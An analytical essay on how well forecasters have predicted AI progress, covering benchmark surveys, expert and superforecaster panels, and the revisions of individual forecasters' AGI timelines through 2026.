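The MATH and MMLU forecasts support the claim that past forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy also found that Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks in a tournament with cash prizes. The claim is weaker for older forecasts, since Alexander judged the 2016 survey as a whole "just right". People retell the most dramatic failures most often, which makes the record look more one-sided than it is.

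Even a long run of misses in one direction doesn't show that a forecaster habitually errs that way. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether scores will rise by 10 points a year or by 20, and sensibly predicts 15. If the true figure is 20, the forecast will be too low this year and probably next year as well, until the forecaster is convinced of the higher figure. One of Carlsmith's readers thinks this is why financial markets seem to revise their interest-rate forecasts in predictable directions. The writer Benjamin Todd gives a similar explanation for his own errors in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was too low because the new trend continued.

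Other errors came from bad data. Another reader of Carlsmith recalls an argument people made between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth had to stop soon, and progress would stall unless AGI came first. The logic was reasonable, but compute was actually doubling every six to ten months, which left much more room for growth. The error about algorithmic progress in Cotra's model was just as specific. Once a forecaster corrects a wrong number, that mistake is no reason to move the date further.

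The misses also share a few causes, so they are not all independent. If a forecaster's medians are unbiased and five results are independent, all five will exceed their medians only 3% of the time. If a single cause drives all five, that will happen half the time. The tournament's four failures on AI all involved results from the same few language models, and chain of thought alone affected most of the mathematics results. A dozen misses on language and mathematics may amount to two or three separate surprises, too few to tell whether the forecasters were biased or unlucky.

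Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models keep getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reasoning models, which developers trained on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but in 2025 the models became much better at mathematics and still couldn't reliably book a flight.

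Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar divide in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including one that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly test scores would rise could therefore still be right about AI's effects on the world, or even expect them too soon.

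Finally, forecasters may already have corrected their forecasts. Lifland did so within weeks of the first MATH results. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress, and he moved his median for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). If he moved it again because of the same results, he would be counting them twice. Later forecasts can test whether forecasters in general have corrected enough.

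### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people, and their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The forecasts were especially accurate for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The median forecast was 1.1, and the best AI score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI.

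The timing of the survey makes these results less impressive. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after it opened, and o3's FrontierMath score was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Those respondents had underestimated progress, as the 2021 forecasters had, and the overall median looks accurate partly because later respondents had seen o3's score.

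Two of the larger forecasting errors began with outdated figures. The survey gave respondents a Cybench record of 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. It also put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling Epoch's estimate gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, so better data would have removed only part of the error.

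The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be in several areas. By Epoch AI's count, the answer to three of these questions was yes. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Without the weapons question, the error falls to 0.14. The result of that question is doubtful because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to call the result ambiguous.

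On one question, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They predicted 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Cotra entered her forecasts a week before o3 appeared. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion. Her results don't fit the usual complaint that forecasters are too cautious about benchmarks and too hopeful about practical use. A general correction for past underestimates would have made her benchmark forecasts worse.

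### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have again mostly underestimated the pace of progress, though some can't be judged until the year ends. Several of the clearest cases come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public new questions.

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

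The experts also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in about eight months means the horizon doubles every seven months, but a rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 in mid-2030 means doubling takes almost three years. Different people may have produced the two medians, but as a group the experts forecast a sharp slowdown just as the trend was speeding up.

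For the long run, the panel's median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote 2050 by itself, but the two answers together imply only a 40% chance by then:

80% × 50% = 40% by 2050

80% × 75% = 60% by 2065

The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI was 2047. The standard is high, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Each panelist is also predicting when the other panelists will say AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives.

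The panel offers better evidence of changing opinions than most surveys because it questions the same people again. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The rule on revisions applies to expected levels because they are averages, so a coherent group would have no reason to anticipate a rise in its own. AI surprised both groups a little in those nine months, and the superforecasters more. But only 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

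Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included ten tasks. She gave AI systems an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each of the five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed the list in mid-August with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old | done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | not done |
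| Organising | A child's birthday party | unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | possible this year |
| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | A very good ten-hour text game | not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | done | A paper for a top journal | "beaten in spirit" |

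Cotra's probabilities add up to five successes by the end of December. If we count the probable and doubtful successes, there had been four by mid-August, when about three-fifths of the time had passed and an even pace would have produced three. Progress was therefore about 30% ahead of her forecast, at the low end of her own estimate of 30% to 50%. Because the list is so short, one disputed case changes this result a lot. For example, several people who replied to her on X doubted that the systems could explain their research well enough to write the paper.

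In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She doesn't think the early arrival of smaller milestones should automatically raise that estimate, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. This is a fair reason for caution. But unlike Christiano with his Olympiad bet, she hadn't said beforehand how much early success would change her mind, so readers can't tell whether her response is consistent.

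Todd's October 2026 comparison covers the widest range of forecasters. He concludes that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He includes his own forecasts from August 2025, when he joined the Institute's panel. The table shows some of his examples alongside the AI Digest survey.

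| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

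The two FrontierMath forecasts are hard to reconcile. The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd had at least six more months of information and expected faster progress than most of the panel, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the respondents' forecast for the end of 2025. The respondents came mostly from an audience that expected AGI soon, while the panel was broader. A claim that forecasters have or haven't corrected their old mistakes is unclear unless it specifies which forecasters.

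The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

His ranking of the groups is less certain. The superforecasters in the Institute's spring round expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, while the experts expected it two years later, and so far the earlier date looks more accurate. He is also generous to the company leaders when he says that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well, since that allows them to be wrong by a factor of three. Their boldest claims are still unresolved. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI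 by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6%.

Progress was slower than one group forecast. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, by Todd's figures.

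The past underestimates justify earlier forecasts only from people who have recently underestimated progress themselves, and mainly on the kinds of question where they did so. On the evidence of 2026, most of the Institute's panel should have moved their forecasts earlier, while *AI 2027* should have given later dates.

### The swing of 2025 and 2026

Timelines shortened after OpenAI's reasoning models appeared in late 2024, lengthened in the second half of 2025, and shortened again in 2026. According to Wiblin, the Metaculus date for the "first general AI system" moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Ordinary drift could explain perhaps a year of that 28-month shift.

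Wiblin offers several reasons for the rest. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seems to have come from giving them more time to think about each question. Developers could raise that time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips for another hundredfold increase. Training by reward was also very inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a model learned perhaps a millionth as much per unit of compute this way as in ordinary next-word training. Models also didn't improve on the job as a new employee does.

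Wiblin was unsure of his explanation because AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and had each time found something else to scale up. His doubt was justified, as measured progress in coding and mathematics did not slow in 2026.

Kokotajlo's forecasts are an example of the swing in one person's views. The AI Futures Project has collected his median forecasts for the arrival of AGI from 2018 onward, and a selection follows. The first two are rough conversions from probabilities he gave for 2040, and his definition of AGI has varied somewhat.

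| Date of forecast | Median | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | for a "point of no return" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him that high benchmark scores would leave large gaps to close |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster |
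| November 2025 | about 2030 | progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | faster progress in coding |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had put off his prediction from 2027 to about 2030, but they were comparing a mode with a median. The AI 2027 scenario used that year because Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it the single most likely one, or mode. A median is usually later than a mode when the forecast has a long tail of late dates, and Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was already 2028. His median had therefore moved by about two and a half years.

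In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he explains why he moved his forecast earlier again. The forecast is for an "automated coder", AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, because METR had improved its measurements and new models had stayed on the faster trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

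The faster doubling comes from measurements that anyone can check, while the lower requirement is close to a gut feeling. A simple extrapolation from the 1.5-hour record of April 2026, with 2,000 hours in a working year, shows how much each one matters:

| Horizon required | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | 48 months |
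| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | 42 months |

The faster doubling brings the forecast date forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement by only 6. This comparison suggests that Kokotajlo was mostly learning from data, although the group's own model is more complicated and gives earlier dates. The reversal does not indicate overreaction, since a coherent forecaster will often revise an estimate in one direction and then the other.

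The forecasts still show signs of noise. From January 2025 to January 2026 his median moved more than three years later, and in the next three months it moved a year and a half earlier. He changed it partly because of the opinions of people in the same small circle, who read the same results and one another's forecasts. A forecaster commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave his own dates, then corrected himself after thinking it over and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Carlsmith says his risk estimates also vary from day to day, depending on which arguments he has in mind.

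Lifland and Kokotajlo work together on the same model and see the same data. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was the beginning of 2035, four years after Kokotajlo's. In April, both men moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, which left the gap as wide as before.
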